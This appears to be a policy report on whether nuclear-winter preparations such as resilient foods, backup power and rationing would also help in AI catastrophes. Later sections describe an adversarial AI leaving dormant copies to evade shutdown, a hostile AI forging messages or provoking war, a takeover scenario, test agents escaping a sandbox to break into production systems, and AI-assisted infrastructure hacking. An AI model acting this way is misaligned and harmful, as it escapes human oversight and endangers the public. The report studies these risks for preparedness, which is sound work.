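# Does preparing for nuclear winter also protect against AI catastrophes?

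## What nuclear-winter preparations are, and how to test them against AI scenarios

Nuclear winter is the cooling that climate models predict after a large nuclear war. Smoke from burning cities would carry soot into the stratosphere, where it could stay for years, blocking sunlight, lowering temperatures and reducing rainfall over the world's farmland. Since David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce published *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* in 2014, a small group of researchers has studied how people could eat, keep warm and communicate during a nuclear winter. This report calls their proposals "nuclear-winter preparations", though much of the work also covers volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and long blackouts.

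*Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, a recent review of the field by García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025), names rapid AI progress as a possible contributor to both nuclear war and a worldwide failure of infrastructure. Adding AI as a cause does not settle whether existing preparations would work. Stored grain feeds people regardless of who started the war, but an AI system that keeps working against the survivors is a different kind of problem from summer frost.

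### Two kinds of loss

Sunlight loss is a catastrophe in which soot, ash or dust blocks sunlight and cools the ground, so that crops fail. Researchers call it an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario. A nuclear war, a very large volcanic eruption, or an asteroid or comet impact could cause it. In the most severe nuclear case, models show staple crops falling by up to about 90% in the worst year. Because the damage comes through the weather, factories, ports and power stations away from the fighting may keep running.

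Infrastructure loss is a long, very wide failure of electricity and the industry that depends on it, under normal sunlight; the literature's term is global catastrophic infrastructure loss. García Martínez and colleagues list four mechanisms that could cause it:

- a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which is a burst of electromagnetic energy from a nuclear explosion far above the ground that can damage grids and electronics over a large area
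- a solar storm that disables transformers and transmission lines
- coordinated cyberattacks on grids and industry
- a pandemic so deadly that the people who run critical infrastructure die or stay at home.

In this scenario, sunlight and rainfall are unchanged, but farmers lose fertiliser, pesticides, fuel and irrigation, and yields of the main staple crops fall by a third to a half.

Jehn (2024), in *Resilient foods*, explains the difference between sunlight loss and infrastructure loss in terms of energy. Sunlight loss reduces the solar energy that reaches the food system, while infrastructure loss leaves that energy intact but cuts the other inputs to modern farming. He sorts foods by which loss they suit. Protein made in industrial tanks suits sunlight loss, and simple greenhouses suit infrastructure loss. Seaweed suits both because it needs little light and people have farmed it for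 centuries with simple equipment.

Greenhouses fit his categories less neatly than he suggests. García Martínez and colleagues count them among the responses to sunlight loss and cite an estimate that they could supply around 30% of the world's food after the first year. They also warn that the plastic cover might block too much of the already weak light. Expanding greenhouses rapidly would also be harder once industry has stopped, because they need plastic.

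Both categories are simplifications. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) covers only the first kind of loss. It assumes that all crops, wild plants and fish become unavailable, that infrastructure stays undamaged, and that the United States has to feed itself without trade. The author acknowledges that a disaster arising from armed conflict would also kill people and wreck infrastructure. A full-scale nuclear war could cause both losses at once. Most of the industrial options would then disappear, and people would have to rely on saving food and producing it with low technology.

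### Four families of preparation

Food and reserves have received by far the most attention. The world's food stocks would last about six months, but a nuclear winter could last five to ten years. García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues (2022) judge in *Methane Single Cell Protein* that storing enough food for the whole period would be too expensive. Researchers therefore look for resilient foods, meaning foods that producers can make affordably and at scale after a particular kind of catastrophe.

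Some of the largest gains would come from people eating crops that now go to other uses. Animals eat 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and another 9% goes to biofuels and other uses. If people ate all of these crops themselves, the calories available to them would rise by about 70%. Other proposals include moving cold-tolerant crops such as potatoes and rapeseed towards the tropics, clearing new cropland, farming seaweed, and converting paper mills to make sugar from wood.

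Backup power is a smaller field, and much of the work comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research charity. In 2025 ALLFED published a study of modified cars that generate electricity from wood gas, a fuel released when wood is heated with little air, and another on how to turn a household oven into a wood-burning stove. Both would be useful if infrastructure failed. Solar panels would keep working through many blackouts, but this backup does not transfer to severe sunlight loss, which could cut combined wind and solar generation by up to 59%.

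Researchers have studied communications even less. The main proposals are satellites hardened against electromagnetic pulses and a network of shortwave radios, whose signals cross oceans by reflecting off the upper atmosphere and need no cables, towers or satellites. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2024), a study of crop yields under infrastructure loss, lists backup communication as a subject for future research because people would have to coordinate the production of food and other necessities.

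The last family consists of plans for rationing, price controls and food vouchers, for keeping trade open, and for keeping a government working. Modelling suggests that these plans matter a great deal. García Martínez and colleagues cite one estimate that, if international food trade stopped completely in a severe nuclear winter, famine would affect between 32% and 85% of people even with various resilient foods in production.

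### Who does the work, and what states have adopted

David Denkenberger and Ray Taylor founded ALLFED in 2017. It describes itself as the only organisation focused solely on resilience to a global catastrophic failure of the food system, and in 2025 it had to halve its budget after a key funder reduced its support. Its influence on the literature is large for its size. A bibliometric review to which its own team contributed found that four of the ten most prolific authors on existential and global catastrophic risk are associated with ALLFED. A separate group of climate scientists produced the main projections of crop loss, but many of the estimates of what resilient foods could provide come from one circle of authors who build on their own earlier results, which is a reason to treat those estimates with some caution.

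Governments have done little to prepare. García Martínez and colleagues find "little to no preparation" for deploying measures that could offset a sudden loss of food production. Researchers have outlined national plans for Argentina and New Zealand. The New Zealand work covers energy, water, transport and communications as well as food, and recommends stockpiling seed and critical machine parts.

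Britain partly recognises the risk of severe food shortages. Its National Risk Register includes unlikely events that could cause catastrophic disruption. *Government must engage more with households communities and industry*, from the National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog, lists a national power outage, a pandemic and a nuclear accident among those that could lead to food shortages. But in a survey it cites, 75% of people had not come across any emergency preparedness advice in the past year. Two-thirds said they had food that would last about three days without cooking, which is enough for a bad storm but very little for a loss of food supplies that lasts for years.

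### Prevention, response and resilience

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, divides defences against extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from reaching a global scale, and resilience keeps humanity alive after a global catastrophe. For AI, research on making systems do what their designers intend is prevention, and cutting a dangerous system off from its network is response. Nuclear-winter preparations, such as seaweed farms, belong almost entirely to resilience, so they do little to make AI systems safer.

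Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, applies similar terms to loss of control, a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. He uses "resilience" to mean two things. The first is security engineering that keeps control recoverable, such as physical switches that let people shut down energy infrastructure quickly. The second is limiting the harm that emergency measures would do to the public, for which he prioritizes food supply, medicines and backup power. Only the second overlaps with nuclear-winter preparations. That overlap could still matter a good deal, because he expects leaders to order a drastic shutdown more readily if they know that people can survive it.

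### The AI scenarios

Six scenarios cover most of the ways in which AI could plausibly cause harm on the scale these preparations address:

- Nuclear war: AI helps to start a nuclear exchange, for example through its use in weapons systems or military decisions.
- Attack on infrastructure: people using AI, or an AI system acting on its own, disable power grids and the industry that depends on them.
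- Failure of AI-run systems: companies and utilities hand essential operations to AI, and those systems fail together without any attack.
- Economic collapse: AI disrupts employment, finance or trade so badly that people cannot buy food, although farms still produce it.
- Containment shutdown: authorities deliberately switch off data centres, networks or power to stop an AI system that is out of control.
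- Takeover: AI systems come to hold decisive power, and people cannot win it back.

Food researchers already study the loss of sunlight after a nuclear war and the loss of electricity after an attack on the grid. An economic collapse may involve neither, and an AI takeover might leave sunlight, the grid and harvests intact but end people's control over what happens to them.

Preparations for nuclear winter may well have mixed results against other catastrophes, as locations do. *No Place to Hide?* surveys which places on Earth would best withstand various global catastrophes, including nuclear war, large cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses and pandemics, and finds none that is resilient to all of them. Australia does well across the widest range of scenarios but still depends on continued trade. The qualities that help, such as isolation and self-sufficiency in food, often conflict with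 each other.

### Four questions

Whether a given preparation helps in a given scenario comes down to four questions.

1. Does the scenario take away what the preparation replaces? A resilient food replaces a lost harvest. But famines often occur while there is enough food, as ALLFED's *How catastrophes impact access to food* points out, because the people who most need it cannot get it for financial or political reasons. Extra production does little for them directly, and vouchers or price controls might do a lot.

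2. Do the preparation's own inputs survive? Moersdorf and colleagues assume in their estimates for farming without industry that people can still make and distribute hand tools and animal-drawn tools. Without those tools, losses would be higher. Moving crops to new regions likewise takes large quantities of seed, and training for farmers who have never grown the crop before.

3. Is an adversary adapting to the preparation? Soot does not react to a greenhouse. Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control, which ends once someone breaks the links between the systems involved, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system works against each countermeasure. Such a system might leave dormant copies of itself on scattered devices and start again when the authorities relax. Human attackers adapt too: whoever plans to bring down a grid can read the published plan for restarting it.

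4. Do people still control the food, land and power afterwards? Every rationing plan presupposes somebody who can enforce it. García Martínez and colleagues leave open, even without AI, whether some shocks are so large that social order breaks down however well people have prepared. Where regaining control from an AI system is impossible, Gruetzemacher sees no role for plans of response and recovery at all, and puts the effort into keeping that situation from arising.

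Some answers matter more than others, so they can't be added into a score. A preparation that lacks its inputs produces nothing, whatever the other answers are. An adversary that adapts makes a preparation less dependable but may not defeat it. Some preparations also pass only partly. For example, a radio network may still work when nobody can be sure who is speaking.

### A worked example: the single-cell protein plant

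Single-cell protein is edible protein from microbes that grow in industrial tanks on gas, hydrogen or sugar. In the version that García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues analyse, bacteria feed on methane, the main component of natural gas. Ammonia supplies the nitrogen, and an air-separation unit supplies pure oxygen. The overall reaction is:

CH₄ + 1.453 O₂ + 0.104 NH₃ → 0.521 biomass + 0.479 CO₂ + 1.687 H₂O

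"Biomass" means the bacterial cells, which are typically around 70% protein. Machines remove the water, break the cells open and dry them to a powder. Another treatment must reduce the nucleic acids, which can cause gout and kidney stones in people who eat a lot of unprocessed bacteria. The process needs no sunlight, soil or rain.

The reference plant in the study makes about 100,000 tonnes a year. It draws 48 to 50 megawatts of electricity and uses 0.22 to 0.28 billion cubic metres of gas a year as feedstock. Construction would take 87 weeks and cost $329 million at the normal pace, or take 27 weeks and cost $481 million with crews working around the clock.

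In a sunlight-loss scenario, the plant does well on all four questions. It replaces protein that crops no longer provide. Its inputs remain available if industry survives, as the study assumes, and the collapse of farming would even free ammonia now used for fertiliser. There is no adversary, and governments can still direct money and labour to construction.

Speed is the weak point. Even if $489 billion a year of investment moved over from related industries, the plants would meet only 7% to 11% of the world's protein needs by the end of the first year, and would take roughly two and a half to four and a half years to meet all of those needs. A world with six months of food would need other foods to fill the gap. Full coverage would take between 2,400 and 3,900 plants of the reference size, and the industry is starting from very little. Zawya's *Saud-listed SIIG says work to start of $373mln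 bio-protein project in Jubail* describes a Saudi project that aims to produce 50,000 tonnes a year, with commercial production from 2028. Solar Foods (2026), a Finnish company that feeds its microbes on hydrogen, plans to expand from 160 to 6,400 tonnes a year.

In a long blackout, the same plant fails on the second question. People still need the protein, but the fermenter and the air-separation unit, which together use most of the plant's electricity, both stop. A plant with its own gas-fired generator might keep running for a time, but it would still need gas and ammonia from industries that the blackout has also hit. Nobody could build hundreds of new plants in those conditions. The dry powder already in the warehouse has a long shelf life, and that stock would be most of what the plant could contribute while the power was off.

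## An AI-triggered nuclear war

These preparations fit an AI-triggered nuclear war better than any other AI scenario, because researchers designed most of them for nuclear war. AI could change how likely a war is, and perhaps how many weapons the two sides fire. But once cities burn, soot blocks sunlight, temperatures fall and harvests fail in the same way whether a president, a faulty sensor or an AI system set off the war.

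AI could make a nuclear war more likely in several ways. If one side can plan and strike faster with AI, leaders on the other side have less time to decide whether an attack is real. AI software that reads satellite and radar data could report missiles that do not exist. Attackers could use AI to break into command systems and send false orders or block real ones. A person, or an AI system acting on its own, could also provoke a war deliberately, for example with forged messages. García Martínez and colleagues base the link between AI progress and nuclear war on 2023 work by Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke. AI would add to a risk that already outweighs the other causes of sunlight loss. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) cites rough estimates of 1% a year for nuclear war and 0.01% a year for a supervolcano eruption.

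### From burning cities to famine

The heat from a nuclear explosion over a city ignites materials kilometres away, and the blast wave wrecks buildings and starts more fires in the rubble. If there is enough to burn and the weather is right, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries smoke upwards. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, examines what happens to the smoke next.

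The effect of soot on the climate depends most on how high it rises. Rain and contact with the ground remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but it can stay for years in the stratosphere, which is above the weather and where air mixes slowly between heights. Less sunlight reaches the ground as soon as the soot spreads. Land cools quickly and oceans more slowly, and rainfall changes within about two weeks. Smoke and nitrogen oxides also damage the ozone layer, so more ultraviolet light reaches plants.

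The severe scenario in most food research is a full-scale war between Russia and the United States that begins in May, with 4,400 explosions of 100 kilotonnes each over cities. The war puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. By the end of the second year, the world's croplands are on average 16°C colder and receive 85% less sunlight and 68% less rain. *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) applies these conditions to models of crops and fisheries. In these models, crop production falls by 89%, and more than five billion people, about three-quarters of the world's population, could die of hunger.

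Smaller wars could also cause famine. Xia and colleagues modelled six scenarios, with 5 million to 150 million tonnes of soot, and found mass food shortages in almost every country once the soot exceeded 5 million tonnes. They estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people. The damage shrinks more slowly than the amount of soot, because very thick smoke already blocks so much light that adding more makes less difference.

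### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* reports that scientists are divided over these projections. Much of the disagreement is about the fires, a step that comes before any climate modeling.

The argument for a severe nuclear winter depends on how much smoke burning cities would produce and how high it would rise. Cities contain a lot of material that burns, and there is evidence that intense fires can push smoke as high as the lower stratosphere. Black carbon, the dark part of soot, then absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further, to heights where rain can't wash it out.

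The argument for a milder one questions whether the soot would get that far. The National Academies committee lists the main reasons for doubt:

- Building materials and fire-safety standards have changed, so the city fires of the past may be a poor guide.
- A blast can put out flames as well as start them, and researchers know little about how rubble burns.
- Where fuel is sparse, fire may advance in a line with the wind instead of forming a firestorm.
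- Rain may wash out much of the soot on its way up. How much depends partly on the organic compounds that coat the particles, which affect how easily they take up water.

It is also unclear how many weapons would fall on cities. The committee's largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads, less than half the number of explosions in the 150-million-tonne case. The committee recommends that modellers study a realistic mix of urban and other targets, and says countries would more plausibly use about half of their arsenals than all of them. At the launch, the National Academies urged researchers to look less at extreme cases and more at the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

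None of this provides an alternative estimate. The committee did no modelling and did not estimate how much cooling its scenarios would cause. The 150-million-tonne case is therefore best read as a stress test. The dispute matters more for some preparations than for others. García Martínez and colleagues suggest that if the loss of sunlight is mild, the best response is probably to keep trade open and stop giving crops to animals and fuel plants. Only a severe loss would require nearly every food they review, including the expensive industrial ones. A government that doubts the worst projections still has good reason to prepare the cheap measures.

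### The main responses

The table shows the main responses and when Rivers and colleagues assume each one starts. The outputs come from several studies with different assumptions, so they cannot simply be added together.

| Response | When it starts | What it could provide | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting animal feed and biofuel crops | Biofuels after 6 months, feed after 12 | About half of the calories in today's crops | High prices or new laws; slaughter and meat preservation |
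| Relocating cold-tolerant crops | Better harvests after 10 months | About 350 kcal per person per day, if trade continues | Seed, fertiliser, training for farmers |
| Seaweed | Farm building after 1 month | Up to 10% of the calories people eat | Rope, boats, drying equipment |
| Greenhouses | Building after 2 months | Around 30% of food needs after the first year | Plastic film, timber, cropland |
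| Sugar from wood fibre | Conversion of paper mills after 2 months | In the United States, up to about half of calorie needs | Mills, wood, electricity |
| Single-cell protein | Building after 2 months | 7% to 11% of world protein needs after a year | Natural gas, ammonia, steel, electricity |

Redirecting crops needs no new technology, and high prices would cause some of it to happen anyway. In 2022, American ethanol plants used maize with enough calories for about 600 million people. But biofuel laws in the United States and elsewhere usually require a fixed volume of biofuel regardless of the harvest, so a bad year leaves less for food and animal feed. García Martínez and colleagues propose suspending the requirement when food prices are very high, which would act as a food reserve without the cost of storage. Livestock farmers would quickly have to stop breeding animals, since slaughterhouses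 would struggle to process whole herds at once.

Redirecting animal feed to people provides less food than figures from a normal year suggest, because when the harvest has fallen by nine tenths, there is also less feed to redirect. Much of the benefit comes early, from grain already in storage.

Relocation means growing potatoes, sugar beet, rapeseed and wheat in the tropics, where large areas would probably stay free of frost in the growing season. Rivers and colleagues represent the gain with a simple formula:

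improved share of normal yield = (remaining share)^0.80

In the coldest year, production rises from 11% of normal to 0.11^0.80, or about 17%, a gain of just over half but still very low. Land that produces nothing gains nothing from the change, because zero to any positive power is zero. The researchers chose the exponent to match their average estimate for the coldest year, so the formula is a summary and not a law of plant growth. It does not account for the mistakes of farmers growing an unfamiliar crop, or for the possibility that a country can't import the seed.

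Seaweed grows quickly, but equipment limits how fast farms can be built. Building them at the modelled rate of 2,100 square kilometres a day would take about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope daily. World production in 2016 was 223.5 tonnes a day, so rope makers would have to increase output roughly 300-fold. There is enough raw polymer, but manufacturers would have to build more machines to twist it into rope. Drying the crop would also be difficult in a cold, humid climate, and it accounts for about half of the cost. Rivers and colleagues cap seaweed at a tenth of the diet because it contains a lot of iodine and many people digest it poorly.

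Building the greenhouses would take an even larger industrial effort. The model assumes 190 million hectares of simple plastic-covered structures, while the world had about 1.3 million hectares of greenhouses in 2019. The new greenhouses would stand on existing cropland, so some of their output would replace food otherwise grown outdoors.

Sugar from wood is faster to produce because existing paper mills already collect and pulp wood, and a further process turns the cellulose into sugar. A day's calories would cost about $0.43 to $0.91, against $1.65 to $2.81 for single-cell protein from methane. But people can't live on sugar alone, and single-cell protein supplies the protein it lacks. Rivers and colleagues therefore use both, converting two-thirds of the world's paper mills first and putting the remaining industrial resources into single-cell protein.

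### A calorie budget for the coldest year

A rough budget combines these foods for the whole world in the coldest year of the 150-million-tonne scenario. It assumes that trade continues, people eat all edible crops themselves, and grazing animals live on grass and crop waste. The minimum need is 2,100 kcal per person per day.

The starting point is today's harvest, which Rivers and colleagues put at 3,898 million tonnes of dry food, with 4 million kcal per tonne, for 7.72 billion people. That is about 5,530 kcal per person per day, more than twice what people need.

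| Source of food | How the figure arises | kcal per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor crops, without relocation | 11% of 5,530 | 610 |
| Gain from relocation | From 11% to 17% of 5,530 | 330 |
| Greenhouses | 30% of 2,100 | 630 |
| Seaweed | 10% of 2,100 | 210 |
| Milk from grass and crop waste | 8.5% of 2,100 | 180 |
| Fish | 35 kcal today, less 29% | 25 |
| Stored food | Six months' supply spread over 53 months | 240 |
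| Total before waste | | 2,225 |
| Total after 10% waste | | about 2,000 |

Food is scarcest in the model during the 53 months. Wood sugar and single-cell protein would have to supply the missing 100 kcal or so per person per day. If sugar alone filled the gap, the world would need about 70 million tonnes a year, roughly twice what the United States could make by converting all its suitable factories.

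The budget nearly balances, but it depends heavily on optimistic estimates. Without the greenhouses, the total after waste falls to about 1,440 kcal, or 68% of the minimum. The milk estimate assumes that modern dairy cows can live on poor fodder such as straw, which nobody has properly tested. If animals and biofuel plants kept using half of the crops, as they do today, people would lose about another 420 kcal after waste. The greenhouses would require a huge building programme, while stopping the feeding of grain to animals would mainly require a law and people to enforce it.

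An average also doesn't show who would have the food. Much of it would come from the tropics and coasts, while many people in colder countries would have almost no harvest.

### Adaptation with and without trade

Rivers and colleagues, most of whom work at ALLFED, modelled this problem month by month over ten years, once for the world with trade and once for each country without it. Their program schedules when stored grain is eaten, animals are slaughtered and seaweed is harvested, so that the hungriest month has as much food as possible. The result is the percentage of people who could get 2,100 kcal a day in that month if everyone else got nothing.

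With no trade and no adaptation, the figure is 15%. The other results are:

| Measures in place | Without food trade | With food trade |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste; some feed and biofuel crops go to people | 29% | 52% |
| Also rationing, and people's needs come before feed and fuel | 51% | 69% |
| Also all the resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

Trade and resilient foods make each other more useful. Resilient foods add 17 percentage points without trade and 40 points with it. Trade lets a coastal country that grows more seaweed than its people can eat send the surplus to people inland. Resilient foods might also help keep trade going, since governments are more willing to export food when they expect to have enough at home.

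Trade matters even with normal sunlight. In the model, 2020 harvests without trade meet only 94% of needs, even with the same rationing and priority for people, because some countries do not grow enough for themselves.

Rationing matters because resilient foods arrive late. Without rationing, they add only 11 points in the no-trade case. In Nigeria, for example, food stocks are small and the growing season comes late in the year, so many people would starve in the first six months, before the new foods were available.

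These results are more optimistic than those of Xia and colleagues, who found that adaptations such as reducing waste would make little difference. The two findings are compatible, because waste reduction is a small part of the package that Rivers and colleagues tested. But 109% is best treated as a ceiling. The estimate assumes planning ten years ahead with full knowledge of the weather and the harvests, while a real government would have to ration grain without knowing how long the winter would last. It also assumes that someone spent $30 million to $300 million on research, pilot plants and plans before the war, and very little of that preparation exists.

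Open trade may be the least realistic assumption. Governments banned food exports during the price rises of 2007 and 2008, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, all tiny shocks compared with a nuclear winter. Bans by a few large exporters could lead most other countries to impose their own.

Trade would shrink even without export bans, because exporters would have less to sell. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models trade in wheat, maize, soybeans and rice. With 37 million tonnes of soot, the amount the paper associates with a major war between India and Pakistan, many countries lost 50% to 100% of these imports. An agreement to keep trading would therefore work only if countries had food to sell, which the resilient foods could provide.

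### If all farming stopped: the United States

*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, by Adin Richards, tests a harder case than any nuclear winter. In this scenario, the United States has no trade but its industry is intact, and it must replace all its farming before its food stocks run out.

How long stored food would last depends heavily on the season. Stocks are lowest in September, just before the maize and soy harvests. With strict rationing, little waste and no grain for animals, they would last 21 to 22 months. Extra fishing and wood sugar might extend this to 26 months. In December, stocks would last almost 70 months.

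Richards compared foods by whether the country already produces enough of the inputs each one needs. Growing all its food under lamps would take about seven times its current electricity supply. Growing algae under lamps would take about 1.7 times that supply, and microbes fed on hydrogen would need three times as much hydrogen as the country now makes. Microbes fed on natural gas would take about 16% of its gas production and 6% of its electricity. Just over 700 large factories could feed everyone for about $530 billion, or 1.9% of a year's national income.

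The country can probably afford this, but it may not have time. Richards drew up a construction schedule with help from Synonym Bio, a company that develops and finances such plants. The schedule allows almost 50 months for the first plant of its kind and about 42 for a later one. Richards estimates that waiving permits and rushing every step would cut these to about 29 and 22 months. After a September disaster, a country with no experience of such plants would probably run out of food before they were ready, while one that had already built some might just finish in time. He warns that even the shorter times rest on aggressive assumptions, particularly with hundreds of plants under construction at once.

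Richards's schedule also casts doubt on other, faster estimates. García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues estimate that crews working around the clock could build a plant of the same size in 27 weeks, less than a third of the time in his best case. The two figures are not fully comparable, because his also covers engineering, ordering equipment, testing and start-up, but the plant cannot produce food until all of those steps are complete. If he is right, single-cell protein would contribute very little in the first two years of a nuclear winter, and sugar, seaweed and relocated crops would have to supply more of the food.

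In a real nuclear winter, the United States would still have some harvest. García Martínez and colleagues report that redirecting crops might be nearly enough to feed its people in the 150-million-tonne case. But in that case, thousands of warheads explode over cities, including many American cities. Richards's calculation would apply better to a country that kept its industry by staying out of the war, although most such countries have smaller food stocks and fewer factories than the United States.

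### What the preparations leave uncovered

Food does not help people whom the explosions kill or injure. Rivers and colleagues leave out deaths from blast, and the National Academies review excludes radioactive fallout. Fallout could make farmland near the targets dangerous to work and contaminate crops and animals that the food models count as available. Preparing for nuclear winter therefore helps most in countries far from the fighting. Australia, New Zealand and Uruguay might feed themselves even in the severe scenario without redirecting any crops, and could then export what they saved.

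Electromagnetic pulses are a more serious problem for the food plans themselves. They could disable power grids, and ordinary bombing would destroy ports, refineries and factories. Many of the responses in the table depend on those industries. Paper mills and fermenters need power, greenhouses need plastic, and seaweed farms need enormous amounts of rope. Without those industries, people would be left with saved food and low-technology farming, and the crops that survived the cold would yield less for lack of fertiliser, fuel and pesticides.

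Plans could fail because of how people behave. Households that expect a famine will buy whatever they can, which raises prices in the first year and leaves poorer people without food. Rivers and colleagues point out that the long-run effect of hoarding is uncertain, since private stores might keep some families alive in the coldest years. Riots could weaken the governments that have to run the rationing. The model also leaves out failing banks, frozen water pipes and a breakdown of trade in seed and fertiliser.

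All of this assumes that AI plays no further part after the war. That is reasonable if a faulty warning system started the war, because governments could disconnect the system. The assumption is less safe if the AI remains hostile, especially if it provoked the war to weaken its human opponents. Such an AI could attack the controls of a fermentation plant or forge messages between governments trying to keep grain moving. Potatoes on thousands of small farms and grain already in village stores would be harder to disrupt through a computer network. But relocated crops can feed the world only if someone can move seed to the tropics and food back out, and shipping and payments both depend on computers. The foods that looked most productive with trade and industry intact would therefore be among the easiest for a hostile AI to disrupt.

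## An AI-enabled attack on the power grid

A large enough cyberattack on the grid could cause infrastructure loss without a war. Backup power and plans for restarting the grid are therefore the most important preparations. Engineers developed many of these to protect against high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Some work just as well against malicious software, but others don't protect against it at all.

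AI has probably made short, local blackouts more likely. The evidence that it could cause a blackout lasting months is much weaker, because keeping a grid down is harder than switching it off.

### What AI systems can do in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks and lets AI systems attack them. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. Attacking it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this model, made by Anthropic, was the first to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed on "Cooling Tower", which The Decoder describes as a simulation of an industrial control system. But it got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about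 its skill with industrial equipment.

A newer version of the model soon did better, completing "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The institute also tracks the length of the longest cyber tasks that leading models can reliably complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the newest models were ahead of that trend.

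These networks were easier targets than a real utility. AISI gave the models a foothold inside the network at the start, no defenders were watching, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI says it can't tell from these results whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

OpenAI made a stronger claim on 1 September 2026, when it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" cyber level, the highest in its safety framework. Under the 2025 version of that framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. The designation is OpenAI's own judgement of Astra's ability to break into computer systems, and does not show that Astra could black out a grid.

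A study from October 2026 looked at industrial targets directly, but tested only planning. Frenos, a cybersecurity company, gave ten models information about industrial systems and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in 18% to 32%, and the best freely downloadable model in 36%. Frenos did not name the models, which makes the results hard to check. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

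### Break-ins outside the laboratory

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped from an isolated environment and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No one had told them to. AND Magazine's *Part 2* reports that 1,206 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board.

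Human attackers also used AI agents that month. CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article, describes twelve waves of attacks by a system built on open-source AI, with up to eight agents dividing the work. The attackers got into a government email system, a nuclear safety regulator and at least seven energy companies. They stole data and passwords, but the article mentions no power outages.

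Stealing data from an energy company is much easier than controlling its equipment, because utilities often keep office computers and industrial controls on separate networks. Yeni Şafak reports that in January, attackers used Anthropic's Claude to find the monitoring screens of a Mexican water utility but failed to reach the controls.

Attackers can also do damage without AI. CBINEWS notes that there is no evidence that AI was used in a series of attacks on water systems in small American towns, where many controllers were on the open internet with default or weak passwords. *Time To Get Prepared?* (Snyder) collects press reports that hackers linked to Iran shut down a small British power generator for four days in July. The government said the wider grid was never at risk. The American grid had avoided a large-scale breach as of March 2026, according to *US grid grows more vulnerable to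 cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026).

### From a break-in to a long blackout

The best-known blackouts caused by hackers were short. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian distribution companies and opened circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect lines. According to CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, they targeted substations that lower the voltage for delivery to consumers. UK Construction Media reports that 225,000 people lost power. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. A year later, malicious software switched off a single transmission substation near Kyiv for about an hour.

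Cyberattacks also played a modest part in Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. CNAS (2025), a defence policy think tank, attributes this to the months of planning and thousands of hours of work that a sophisticated attack takes. Missiles and drones did far more damage to the Ukrainian grid. Many hit substations and large transformers, and by late 2022 the grid was close to collapse.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects. Attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, to work around complex secrecy rules, and to gather enough experts. He argues that AI will mainly ease the shortage of experts, which has held attackers back the most.

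AI may also make prediction easier. MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026) describes an AI model of the power grid from the US government's Argonne National Laboratory that, in demonstrations, did calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. The model is meant for defence, but an attacker with a similar tool and good data about a grid could look for its weak points.

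*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, examines the worst case most closely. It estimates that to cause $100 billion in losses, an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for about a week. Attackers might do this by physically damaging critical equipment, or by triggering a spreading blackout and then stopping operators from restoring power. The study finds no single technical obstacle to either method. The hard part would be coordinating many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

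The size of American utilities helps explain that number. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats a company with about 500,000 customers as a typical mid-size utility and one with 7 to 9 million as large. If each customer represents roughly two people, attackers would have to black out about 100 mid-size utilities, or six large ones, to reach 100 million people. They would need fewer if the failure spread from one network to the next.

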